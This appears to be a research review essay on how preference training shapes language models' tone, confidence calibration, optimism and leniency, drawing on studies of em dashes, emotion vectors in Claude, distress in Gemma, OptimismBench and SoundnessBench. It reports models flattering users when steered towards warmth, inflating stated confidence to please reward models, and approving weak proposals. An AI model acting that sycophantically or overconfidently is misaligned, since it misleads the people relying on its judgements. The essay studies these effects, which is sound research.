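Preference training does not appear to strengthen every habit that people associate with AI. *The Last Fingerprint* found that Llama 3.1 8B's use of em dashes fell from 0.49 per 1,000 words in the base model to zero in the chat model. The test was small, with ten essay topics. The base model wrote four em dashes in 8,186 words and the chat model wrote none in 9,241. If both models used them at the same rate, all four would still appear in the base model's essays about 5% of the time. The chat model's zero is more reliable than the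 base model's rate, because a larger test of two Llama chat models found no em dashes in about 40,000 words.

Other developers' models behave very differently. GPT-4.1 wrote 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words, and the later GPT-5.4 wrote only 1.4. A sample of published essays by people averaged 3.2. *The Last Fingerprint* argues that base models pick up a weak tendency from formatted web pages and that post-training then strengthens or removes it. This is plausible, but no base versions of the models that use em dashes heavily were available for comparison, so the claim that post-training strengthens the tendency is untested.

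### Stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng, Huang and colleagues asked models to answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. They compared two models before and after preference training, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO. The models gave a range of ratings before this training, but mostly gave ratings near the top of the scale afterwards. Reward models scored the same answer higher when it came with a high confidence rating, even if the answer was bad, which likely explains the change.

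Higher confidence did not always make the ratings less reliable, which is usually measured by calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. In a separate set of training runs, ordinary PPO lowered this error for Llama 3 8B in nine of twelve comparisons, although Leng and colleagues summarise the overall result as a deterioration. The model had also become more accurate, so its high confidence was justified more often. On one set of common-sense questions, its accuracy rose from 72% to 76%.

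A cleaner test compares two runs that used the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence rating, but different reward models. One run used an ordinary reward model, and for the other the researchers trained the reward model to favour high confidence in good answers and low confidence in bad ones. On the common-sense questions, accuracy was about 77% in both runs, but the calibration error was 0.22 with the ordinary reward model and 0.12 with the adjusted one. The adjusted reward model also led to a lower error on all six sets of questions that Llama answered directly, without written reasoning. With the ordinary reward model, the ratings barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one only 51% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 59% before RLHF.

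Overconfidence may also have causes other than raters' taste. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data with three methods. Supervised fine-tuning kept the model's confidence well matched to its accuracy, but both DPO and reinforcement learning made the match worse. No human raters were involved, since the preferred answers were the correct ones. This can happen because the methods have different aims. Suppose that, as far as the model can tell, answer A is right in 70% of similar cases. A model trained to imitate the correct answers does best by giving A a probability of 70%, whereas one trained to maximise its reward does best by choosing A every time, unless a penalty discourages this.

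*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed open models through training and found that the probabilities they assigned to words became more concentrated at each stage, including reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. These probabilities can differ from the confidence that models state. Both of these newer studies also used small open models, so they don't show how confident a current commercial assistant sounds.

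### Causes and correlations

For three of these habits, researchers changed the preference data or the reward model and the trained model's behaviour changed with it.

| Habit | Best evidence that preference training causes it | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | Balancing the preference data shortened answers in one setting | Causal |
| Lists and bold text | Planting a bias in the preference data changed how often models used them | Causal |
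| High stated confidence | Changing the reward model changed how well confidence matched accuracy | Causal |
| Overused words | A base and a chat model differ, and raters may slightly prefer the words | Correlational |
| Antithesis | Several preference datasets favour some forms, but Tülu 3 showed no consistent rise | Correlational |
| Em dashes | One small comparison, in which the habit disappeared | Correlational |

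The causal results come from open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger commercial models could respond differently. The correlational cases are weaker evidence, but they matter for research on tone because a habit can be noticeable in chat models and slightly popular with raters without preference training being its main cause. To show that preference training makes models cheerful by accident, researchers would need to change only how the raters or the reward model respond to cheerfulness, then measure the trained model's tone. The GPT-2 experiments by Ziegler and colleagues came close to this, but they rewarded cheerful text on purpose.

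## Does training make a model's tone more positive?

An early sign that RLHF makes language models more positive came from a test for prejudice. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters on crowdworkers' preferences, then had them complete sentences about people of different races and religions. In each prompt, a person asks for help finishing a sentence, such as "The Atheist man was very", and the assistant agrees and repeats the beginning. A sentiment classifier rated the RLHF models' continuations much more positive than those of plain language models, whichever group the sentence described.

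The researchers had doubts about their classifier. One continuation described an atheist as sceptical, critical of religious dogma, and deriving ethical values from reason and observation. Many readers would find this neutral or even admiring, but the classifier gave it a very low score, near zero. The classifier was trained on film reviews, so it may have treated "critical" as a sign of a negative review. Mistakes like this could affect the scores of both kinds of model, so they probably don't explain the whole gap.

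This experiment isolates preference training better than most later ones because Bai and colleagues did not first fine-tune the models on example answers. Apart from a step they compare to simple prompting, they trained the base models only with reinforcement learning. But for part of the data, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers, including toxic language, and marked the worse of two answers, which training then discouraged. A model that has learned not to insult people will describe racial and religious groups more kindly even if no rater cared about cheerfulness. The result may not extend to a topic like grant applications, where insults are already rare.

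*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that preferred answers also had a more positive average sentiment than rejected ones in two more recent public preference datasets. The gap was larger in PRISM, where people made the choices, than in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 did. This preference could be one source of a positive tone, but as with the Arena votes, the evidence is only correlational.

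### Stories with happy endings

Most of the early evidence that chatbots are too positive came from fiction. Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected 819 Wikipedia plot summaries of lesser-known recent films for *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* They gave GPT-4 each film's genre, a reworded title and the opening situation, and had it write its own summary. People with a background in English or story analysis classified 440 of the summaries by how the main character's fortunes rise and fall.

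Plots in which fortunes decline steadily made up 14.6% of the films but 1.3% of GPT-4's stories. Plots in which fortunes fall, rise and fall again made up 9.3% of the films and 1.7% of the stories. Steady rises were about three times as common in GPT-4's stories (13.0%) as in the films (4.4%). The main character's emotions were also more positive and less intense in GPT-4's stories, especially in the second half.

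Tian and colleagues offer RLHF as "one possible explanation" for the happy endings, but they did not test a base model, so the endings could equally have come from pretraining or from example answers. Later studies found similar patterns but did not establish the cause. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) found that characters in AI-written science fiction had more positive relationships with one another than characters in human-written stories. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) measured tension by how hard it was for a model to predict a story's ending, and found less tension in stories from leading models than in any other collection it tested.

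Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, looked at training directly, using four checkpoints of OLMo 32B: the base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Each checkpoint received the first part of a human-written story and continued it. A classifier then labelled the main emotion of every sentence. These are the results for 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*:

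| Share of sentences | Human author | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The base model wrote far more conflict than the human authors, and the final model wrote far less. The shares of warmth and sadness stayed comparatively stable. Conflict is mostly negative, so a story with less of it will tend to score as more positive, even though the narration is flatter rather than more cheerful. GPT-4's stories may have seemed positive for the same reason, since they were also less intense than the films.

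Li and colleagues write that training moved each of these shares further from the human level, but their figures contradict this. Conflict went from 27 points above the human share to about 12 below it, and surprise from 12 points above to 8 below, while the neutral share was about 16 points off both before and after. In three other model families, conflict and surprise together fell from 55–68% of sentences to 33–39%, not far below the human figure of 41%. Post-training clearly makes fiction calmer, but the claim that it overshoots the human level depends mostly on OLMo.

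Preference training probably accounts for part of this change. The base model continued plain text, while the later checkpoints received a chat instruction, so the change of format may explain some of the difference between the base model and the supervised fine-tuned version. But the versions before and after DPO received the same instruction. Li and colleagues report that successive stages of training reduced conflict and surprise and increased neutral narration. The variance in style across stories also fell, from 84% of the human level after supervised fine-tuning to 49% after DPO. The study doesn't show what in the DPO data was responsible. Krasitskii and colleagues found a similar pattern in summaries. Three annotators read 50 pairs and found the RLHF versions more neutral than those written after supervised fine-tuning alone.

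### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Researchers can also look for signs of a model's tone before it has written a word. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They studied its activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text, and looked for a pattern that corresponds to each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "brooding" and "desperate". They built these patterns, called emotion vectors, in four steps:

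1. The model wrote about 1,200 one-paragraph stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, dialogue and circumstances.
2. The researchers ran the stories through the model and averaged its activations over each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
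3. For each emotion, they averaged the results over all its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. What remained was specific to that emotion.
4. They removed the main patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral dialogues, because these were likely to reflect something other than emotion.

In one test, a user mentions taking Tylenol for back pain. When the researchers changed only the number in the prompt, raising the dose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The vectors therefore respond to what a text means, not only to emotional words. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that this is not evidence that the model feels anything.

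They then gave the same prompts, some neutral and some emotionally challenging, to the finished model and its base model. They measured how closely the activations matched each vector at the colon after the word "Assistant", immediately before the reply.

Vectors such as "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable", "gloomy" and "sad" were more active in the post-trained model. "Playful", "exuberant" and "enthusiastic" were less active, but so were "spiteful" and "obstinate". Overall, post-training lowered both valence and arousal, shifting the model toward less positive and less energetic emotions.

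Across the emotions, the shift was similar on neutral and challenging prompts (a correlation of 0.90), though somewhat larger on challenging ones. If training had only taught the model to be grave about grave subjects, neutral prompts would have shown little of this pattern, so the shift seems to be a general change in tone. It could have spread from some prompts to others, but training may also have rewarded it on both kinds.

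The base model already acted like an assistant, however. When asked how it felt about the possibility of Anthropic retiring it, it described itself as "an AI assistant created by Anthropic to be helpful, harmless, and honest". It must have picked up this role from its pretraining data, which may have included conversations with earlier chatbots. When a user called it basically perfect, the base model said it was "flattered by your kind words", while the post-trained model replied that such praise "actually makes me a bit uncomfortable". The study thus compares two versions of an assistant, and the earlier one may already have had some of the cheerfulness people associate with chatbots.

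### Steering a model towards warmth

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the vectors influence what the model writes. They used steering, which means adding a multiple of a vector to the model's activations, or subtracting it, as the model runs. They measured sycophancy and harshness, meaning unnecessary criticism or negativity.

Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made the model more sycophantic, while subtracting any of them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Adding "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also made it harsher, but had mixed effects on sycophancy.

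One test prompt came from a user who believed their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, the model politely suggested coincidence and proposed a way to test the belief. With "loving" added, it told the user their art "connects past, present and future in ways beyond understanding" and ended with a yellow heart. With "loving" subtracted, it rejected the belief more bluntly than it had without steering.

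In this example, a single intervention changed both tone and judgement, which makes it harder to treat a warm tone as separate from the content, at least in this model. Arousal doesn't explain the pattern, because "calm" also increased sycophancy, so a model that becomes more subdued in training won't necessarily become more willing to disagree. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that post-training moved Claude away from both sycophantic enthusiasm and defensive hostility. That fits the vectors that changed, but they didn't test whether those changes made the finished model less sycophantic.

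Other researchers have found similar vectors in open models. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), the main dimension of the emotion vectors correlated with valence at 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B, compared with 0.81 in Claude. The correlation with arousal was weaker and depended on which model had written the stories. It reached 0.45 with Gemma's stories but stayed below 0.21 with Apertus's. The finding that Claude's valence fell may therefore be more reliable than the finding that its arousal fell. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found a similar arrangement of emotions in a model without post-training. This supports Anthropic's view in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) that the vectors come from pretraining and that post-training changes when they become active.

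*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) studied how far adding a positive or negative signal to the activations of OLMo-2-32B affects its choices, using four checkpoints of the model. The effect grew markedly during DPO and shrank slightly in the final stage of post-training. The direction in the activations that represents valence hardly changed from the base model onwards, so DPO seems to have made the model act more on something it already represented. These results concern the model's choices and don't show that DPO made its tone more positive or more negative.

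### Distress in Gemma

Post-training can also make a model much more negative. In *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders gave models impossible number puzzles or ordinary questions, then rejected their answers over several turns. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. A second AI judge rated 260 of the replies and came within one point of the first on 78% of them.

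Google's Gemma and Gemini models were the only ones to show much distress. More than 70% of eight-turn conversations with Gemma 27B reached a score of 5 or higher, compared with less than 1% for models outside these two families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. In one reply, it wrote that it was "clearly failing spectacularly at this problem", and in the worst cases its replies degenerated into capital letters and rows of sad faces.

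To find out whether this began in pretraining, the researchers compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 27B, Qwen 2.5 32B and OLMo 32B. They prefilled the models' replies with the openings of 20 frustrated replies from Gemma, each cut off where the emotional language began. They also cut the ten replies to number puzzles after 20 tokens, while the text was still neutral. Claude paraphrased the openings so that Gemma's phrasing would not give its chat version an advantage in continuing them. Each model then wrote 50 continuations of every opening, and the judge scored only the new text.

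The base models behaved fairly similarly. On the number puzzles, none had an average score above 1.5, and on the text questions the averages ranged from 1.5 for Qwen to 2.3 for OLMo. Post-training made Gemma's responses more distressed and those of Qwen and OLMo less so. From the neutral openings, 6% of continuations by the chat version of Gemma were highly frustrated, compared with 2% for its base model and none for the chat versions of Qwen and OLMo.

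Each of the ten openings had 50 continuations, so 6% is about 30 continuations and 2% is about 10. Those continuations could come mostly from a few openings, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The openings were also taken from conversations in which Gemma's chat version had already produced distressed responses, which may have made them especially likely to lead it to do so again. Neither problem explains why post-training had the opposite effect on the other two families.

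Soligo and colleagues had no checkpoints from Gemma's post-training and don't claim to know which part of it caused the distress. They later removed most of the distress with a small amount of DPO. That shows preference training can reduce distress, but not that preference training caused it.

### Kind answers and informative ones

*Inside you are many wolves* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) followed models through preference training itself, but measured kindness instead of emotion. It borrowed a test from research on human politeness, in which someone who has baked a cake asks an expert how it tasted. The prompt gives the expert's real opinion, from one to five stars, and the model chooses what the expert would say from eight options: "terrible", "bad", "good", "amazing" and their negations.

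For a one-star cake, "terrible" is informative and "amazing" is kind. "Not amazing" is a compromise, since it hints at the truth without insulting the baker. The researchers inferred a speaker's priorities from such choices with this formula:

P(remark) ∝ exp(α × [w₁ × informativeness + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × presentation])

Informativeness measures how likely the listener is to work out the speaker's real opinion. Kindness is the average number of stars the listener will infer, so a kinder remark gives the baker a better impression of the cake. Presentation measures how well the remark conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants others to see. That balance is a separate number, φ, from 0 (entirely kind) to 1 (entirely informative). The weights w₁ to w₃ set how much each goal matters, and α sets how consistently the speaker pursues them.

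Murthy and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which contains human choices about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used both DPO and PPO, which gave eight combinations, and measured the models' priorities at regular intervals during training.

The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Models trained on HH-RLHF ended up giving more weight to kindness and less to informativeness than models trained on UltraFeedback. But the starting model appeared to matter more than the data or training method. Qwen put more weight on informativeness than Llama throughout, whichever dataset it was trained on.

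After preference training, all of these models put more weight on being informative (φ) than on being kind. With PPO, φ settled at about 0.7 in all four combinations. With DPO, it was close to 1 for Qwen and lower for Llama. People in the original politeness research had a φ of 0.49 when they were trying to be informative and 0.37 when they were trying to be kind.

The researchers changed the dataset while keeping the model and method fixed, so the data must have caused the difference in kindness, apart from chance variation between runs. Some of the difference may have come from the stage before preference training, when each model learned to imitate the preferred answers in its dataset. The influence of the starting model is harder to interpret because Qwen and Llama were both already chat models, and they may have differed because of their pretraining or their developers' post-training.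 A choice among eight remarks is also weak evidence of how cheerful a model sounds in a long answer.

### Why the studies disagree about direction

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Valence and arousal can change independently, so a model can become both more positive and more subdued. When OLMo wrote less conflict, its stories lost a source of both negative emotion and excitement. The distress Gemma expressed combined low valence with high arousal, whereas Claude's tone moved towards low valence and low arousal. Both would count as "more negative" on a single sentiment score, although a user could easily tell a brooding model from a panicking one.

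The change in tone also depends on the base model's tone. Suppose two developers both produce an assistant with an average valence of 0.3. If one began with a base model at 0.1 and the other with one at 0.5, training made the first model more positive and the second less positive. Bai and colleagues worked with plain language models from before ChatGPT, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's base model already answered as a polite assistant, and this difference alone could reverse the direction of the result.

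Language models may lean positive even before preference training. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, had models rate how it would feel to win or lose small sums of money, on a scale from −50 to +50. People rate gains and losses about equally strongly in the same task. Eight of nine post-trained models rated gains more strongly, and so did the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which on average rated a £5 gain about +41 and a £5 loss about −32. Marks and Vollberg call the base model result preliminary. The lean also depended on the prompt. When two of the post-trained models rated many outcomes in a single prompt, it disappeared in one and reversed slightly in the other. Still, a researcher who tested only chat models might have attributed the lean to preference training.

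The remaining cause is that developers reward different things. The base models of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo scored similarly on the measure of distress, but post-training moved their scores in different directions. Training on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback also moved kindness in different directions, on a smaller scale. The formula for the trained model's odds predicts this.

Few of these results can be traced to preference training. The comparisons of base and chat versions of Claude and Gemma cover everything the developers did after pretraining, and the work on GPT-4's stories includes no comparison with an earlier version of the model. Bai and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of preference training on positivity, but they used models from 2022 and sentences about race and religion.

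## Does training make a model's judgements more optimistic?

A model can sound subdued and still expect too much of a plan, so its judgements need separate tests. The largest comparison of judgements before and after training is OptimismBench, which Cho and Koshiyama released in July 2026. It contains 60 short scenarios about study, work, business, public policy, health habits and everyday life. In one, a student has attended most classes before a final exam but still finds some topics unfamiliar. The researchers ask a model how likely the student is to pass, from 0 to 100, and ask separately how likely the student is not to pass. There are no right answers, because the scenarios are invented. The benchmark instead checks whether the two answers fit together, with a score called Skew:

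Skew = s⁺ − (100 − s⁻)

Here s⁺ is the answer about success and s⁻ is the answer about failure. Two answers that add up to 100 score 0. Cho and Koshiyama interpret a positive average score as optimism and a negative one as pessimism.

By this interpretation, 14 of the 16 chat models tested were optimistic, with averages from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) were pessimistic. When a scenario stated the odds, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, every model repeated them and scored 0, so a chatbot that had seen the fund's record of 30 successes in 100 would probably report it correctly. The nonzero scores came from scenarios where models had to estimate the odds themselves.

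To find out what post-training does, the researchers also compared 11 base models with their chat versions.

| Model | Base | Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
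| Qwen3 8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Skew rose in all four Llama pairs and fell in all five Qwen pairs. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that post-training determines the direction of the bias, and that the direction depends on the model family.

Some of these rows are unreliable because models had to answer in a fixed machine-readable format, which base models often fail to produce. The base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B gave a usable answer only 58–63% of the time. The base version of Mistral Small did so only 10.6% of the time, so its change of −2.8 means very little. The other base models, including those with the three largest changes, gave usable answers at least 91% of the time. The consistency within families is also weaker evidence than it looks. If each change were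 equally likely to be a rise or a fall, all four Llama pairs would rise one time in 16. And the pairs aren't independent, since a developer tends to use similar data and methods for all its models.

### What the score measures

The bigger problem is the score itself. Removing the brackets gives

Skew = s⁺ + s⁻ − 100

so Skew depends only on what the two answers add up to. An optimist who answers 70 for success and 30 for failure scores 0, and so does a pessimist who answers 30 and 70. The paper's startup example, with answers of 70 and 15, scores −15, which counts as pessimistic. In a sample from the appendix, GPT-5.4 gives the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing. Cho and Koshiyama call this pair pessimistic too, because it scores −8, although most people would consider it a hopeful forecast.

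A little algebra shows what the score responds to. Let q be the true chance of success. Suppose a model is optimistic by o points, so that it rates success o points too high and failure o points too low. Suppose it also has a habit of yes-saying, meaning that it adds a points to whatever outcome it is asked about. Then

s⁺ = q + o + a

s⁻ = (100 − q) − o + a

Adding these and subtracting 100 gives Skew = 2a. The optimism cancels out completely. It shows up in a different quantity, which we can call the implied chance of success:

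(s⁺ + 100 − s⁻) / 2 = q + o

Real errors may not be this symmetrical. A model that overrates success but judges failure correctly would get a positive Skew, and could fairly be called optimistic. But a model that judges success correctly and overrates failure would also get a positive Skew.

The appendix gives the average answers about success and failure separately for six chat models. The last column below shows the implied chance of success, calculated with the formula.

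| Model | Success | Failure | Skew | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

GPT-5.4-mini has one of the highest scores on the benchmark because it gives both success and failure probabilities above 50%. Cho and Koshiyama recognise this and describe it as joint inflation, not directional optimism, but their main results still list the model as optimistic. Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku also count as optimistic, although both rate failure as more likely than success. Their implied chances of success are the lowest of the six models, slightly below that of Claude Sonnet, which is labelled pessimistic. However,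 the implied chances all lie within about five points of one another, while Skew varies by almost 21. The models differ mainly in how high their probabilities are in general, whatever the question.

The appendix has no such breakdown for the base models or their chat versions, so the direction of the changes in the 11 pairs is unknown. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the sum of the two answers rose from 101.9 to 121.9. Training may have raised the estimates of success by 20 points, which would be a move towards optimism, or the estimates of failure by 20 points, or both by 10. The researchers released the models' answers, so anyone could calculate which happened. The published figures do show that post-training changes how consistent the answers are, sometimes for the better. The two answers of Llama 3.2 1B added up to 66.3 before post-training and 107.3 after it.

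The same formula is also a problem in a smaller experiment in the study, in which seven models rated how strongly they would recommend an action and, separately, its alternative, such as approving a plan for bike lanes or postponing it for further study. Llama 3.3 70B scored −69.6, which means that its two ratings added up to only about 30 out of 200. Cho and Koshiyama interpret this score as caution, but the model recommended against both options.

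Skew measures a stable trait, though the trait is closer to a tendency to say yes than to optimism. When the researchers translated the scenarios into five other languages, each model's score changed little compared with the differences between models.

### Do models generally say yes?

Most of the chat models in OptimismBench overrated whatever they were asked about, but on other kinds of question some models lean towards answering "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to classify legal texts and varied the wording of the question, for instance from "do you agree" to "don't you agree". In English, the models leaned towards "no", regardless of what "no" implied. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that on questions about probability, some models leaned strongly towards "yes" and others strongly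 towards "no".

It isn't clear that preference training encourages yes-saying either. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* describes earlier work on nine models, in which RLHF made them less sensitive to changes of wording that bias people's answers, but more sensitive to changes that should not matter. Researchers measuring optimism therefore can't correct for a standard amount of yes-saying, and have to measure yes-saying for each model with the same type of question.

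### Approving weak research proposals

Some judgements can be compared with those of human experts. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, and used a language model to extract each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments, without the results. The conference's reviewers had scored every paper for soundness, meaning whether its methods could support its conclusions. The researchers kept the papers on which reviewers largely agreed and dropped those with middling scores, which left 641 strong proposals and 458 weak ones. Twelve models then judged whether each proposal was high or low in soundness.

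| | Weak proposals approved | Strong proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 74.0% | 91.8% |
| Strict prompt | 19.9% | 36.2% |

With the standard prompt, the models approved about 84% of all proposals, although only 58% were strong by the reviewers' scores. Llama 3.3 70B approved 98% of the weak proposals, while GPT-5.4 approved about 35%.

The strict prompt told models to choose "low" unless a proposal was clearly strong. This prevented most of the false approvals, but it also made the models reject nearly two thirds of the strong proposals. The models did not get better at telling strong proposals from weak ones. Strong proposals were 18 percentage points more likely than weak ones to be approved under the standard prompt, and 16 points more likely under the strict one. GPT-5.4, which distinguished them best under the standard prompt, rejected every proposal under the strict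 one.

These approvals could mean that the models noticed the flaws but expected the studies to work anyway, or that they missed the flaws. To test whether models notice flaws, Ho and colleagues took 100 strong proposals and replaced their datasets and measurements with ones from an unrelated field. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%, so it notices glaring flaws. The weak proposals presumably had subtler ones. The more lenient models might also have done worse on this test, since GPT-5.4 was the strictest model under the standard prompt.

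The reviewers' scores are an imperfect standard because reviewers read whole papers, and may have marked a paper down for disappointing results or for a problem that the plan doesn't reveal. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. Among these, the models approved 64.8% of the proposals that the researchers considered weak, almost the same as the 65.3% they approved of those labelled weak from the reviewers' scores.

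The published percentages imply that the two sets of labels agreed on 260 of the 327 proposals, or 80%, compared with about 56% expected by chance. The experts were stricter, rejecting 241 proposals while the reviewers rejected 208. Only one expert judged each proposal, so the study doesn't establish how often a second expert would have disagreed. Still, the experts approved 26% of these proposals and the models approved about 72%, a gap that is hard to explain by errors in the labels.

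### One base model and its chat version

Whether training causes this leniency is much less certain, because the study compares only one base model, Qwen3.5 35B, with its chat version. With the standard prompt, the base model caught 19.0% of weak proposals and the chat model 19.2%, a difference of about one proposal. The base model approved 92.5% of strong proposals and the chat model 92.8%. At least in this model, the leniency seems to have been present before post-training.

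With the strict prompt, however, the base model approved 1.3% of weak proposals and 3.4% of strong ones, while the chat model approved 10.7% and 17.2%. Post-training had made the model more willing to approve both kinds when the instructions discouraged approval. Ho and colleagues see this as modest robustness to pressure from the prompt. It could also be a small shift towards leniency that appears only when approval is rare.

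SoundnessBench suggests that developers may have to correct the optimism during pretraining or earlier. A single pair of base and post-trained models can't support a conclusion that broad, especially a pair from the Qwen family, because the base version may have learned some of a chatbot's leniency from chatbot text in its pretraining data. In OptimismBench, post-training moved Qwen and Llama models in opposite directions. The score is a poor measure of optimism, but it shows that the two developers' training had different effects on judgements. Llama 3.3 70B was the most lenient model in SoundnessBench, but the study didn't test its base version.

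Pretraining alone could plausibly produce leniency. Scientists publish successful experiments more readily than failed ones, and *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that language models inherit this bias from the literature. People's expectations could have a similar effect. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reports that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals, and many OptimismBench scenarios involve such goals, like keeping up an exercise routine.

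### Early forecasts about conversations

The idea that preference training makes forecasts more optimistic is older than either benchmark. In *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?*, Sicilia, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave models the beginning of a real conversation, asked how likely a certain outcome was, and compared the forecasts with what happened. On average, GPT-4 underestimated the chance of bad emotional outcomes (personal attacks, unhappy negotiators and refusals to donate to charity) by about 11 percentage points, and Llama-2-chat 70B by about 6. Averaged over all kinds of outcome, both models were off by only about one point.

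A tendency to answer yes probably doesn't explain this result. The study used four datasets with emotional outcomes. Two concern personal attacks. The other two concern good outcomes, either both negotiators being happy or a donation taking place, and the researchers reversed their labels to study the bad outcomes instead. A model that gave high numbers to everything would overestimate attacks and underestimate the bad outcomes in the other two datasets. These errors would roughly cancel if the datasets counted equally.

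Sicilia and colleagues suggest that RLHF may be responsible, since raters presumably dislike reading about conflict. However, they did not test base models, and one of their results counts against a simple version of this explanation, because the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat underestimated bad outcomes by only 0.4 points even though it had also been through RLHF.

In a follow-up, Sicilia and Alikhani (2024), in *Eliciting Uncertainty in Chain-of-Thought to Mitigate Bias against Forecasting Harmful User Behaviors*, asked five chat models whether a discussion would end in a personal attack. They used 200 discussions from Wikipedia and 200 from Reddit, and exactly half of each set ended in one. The paper reports each model's accuracy and its F1 score, which combines the share of predicted attacks that happened with the share of actual attacks that the model predicted. Together, these two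 figures reveal how many attacks each model predicted:

| | Wikipedia | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual attacks | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 111 | 182 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90 | 165 |
| Mistral 7B | 19 | 78 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 28 | 82 |
| Qwen2 72B | 23 | 41 |

Sicilia and Alikhani conclude that current models are biased against predicting harmful outcomes. That fits the Mistral and Qwen models, which predicted far too few attacks, but on Reddit the Llama models predicted far too many. Every question was about whether an attack would happen, so a model that tends to say "no" would look optimistic and one that tends to say "yes" would look pessimistic. Llama 3.1 8B also had a high Skew in OptimismBench, and a tendency to say "yes" could explain both results. Sicilia and Alikhani write that the role of alignment training is "difficult to confirm" and that pretraining data could matter too.

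### Recent forecasts with known outcomes

Newer studies cover a wider range of events and do not point to a general optimism. The most one-sided results come from finance. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) recorded daily advice from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large stocks, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. When all three models made a call on the same stock, all three calls were "buy" about 97% of the time in calm markets and 96% after the market had fallen.

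These figures somewhat overstate the optimism, because the analysis leaves out advice to hold a stock, which a doubtful model might give. Many of the stocks also did well. Unanimous "buy" calls were right about 7 to 9 percentage points more often than stocks rose in general, so the models may have had some skill. Only 1.8% of Claude's calls were "sell", compared with 27.5% of DeepSeek's. OptimismBench, however, rates DeepSeek's model as optimistic and the two larger Claude models as pessimistic. The model versions may have differed, but a model's Skew doesn't reliably predict how hopeful its advice will be.

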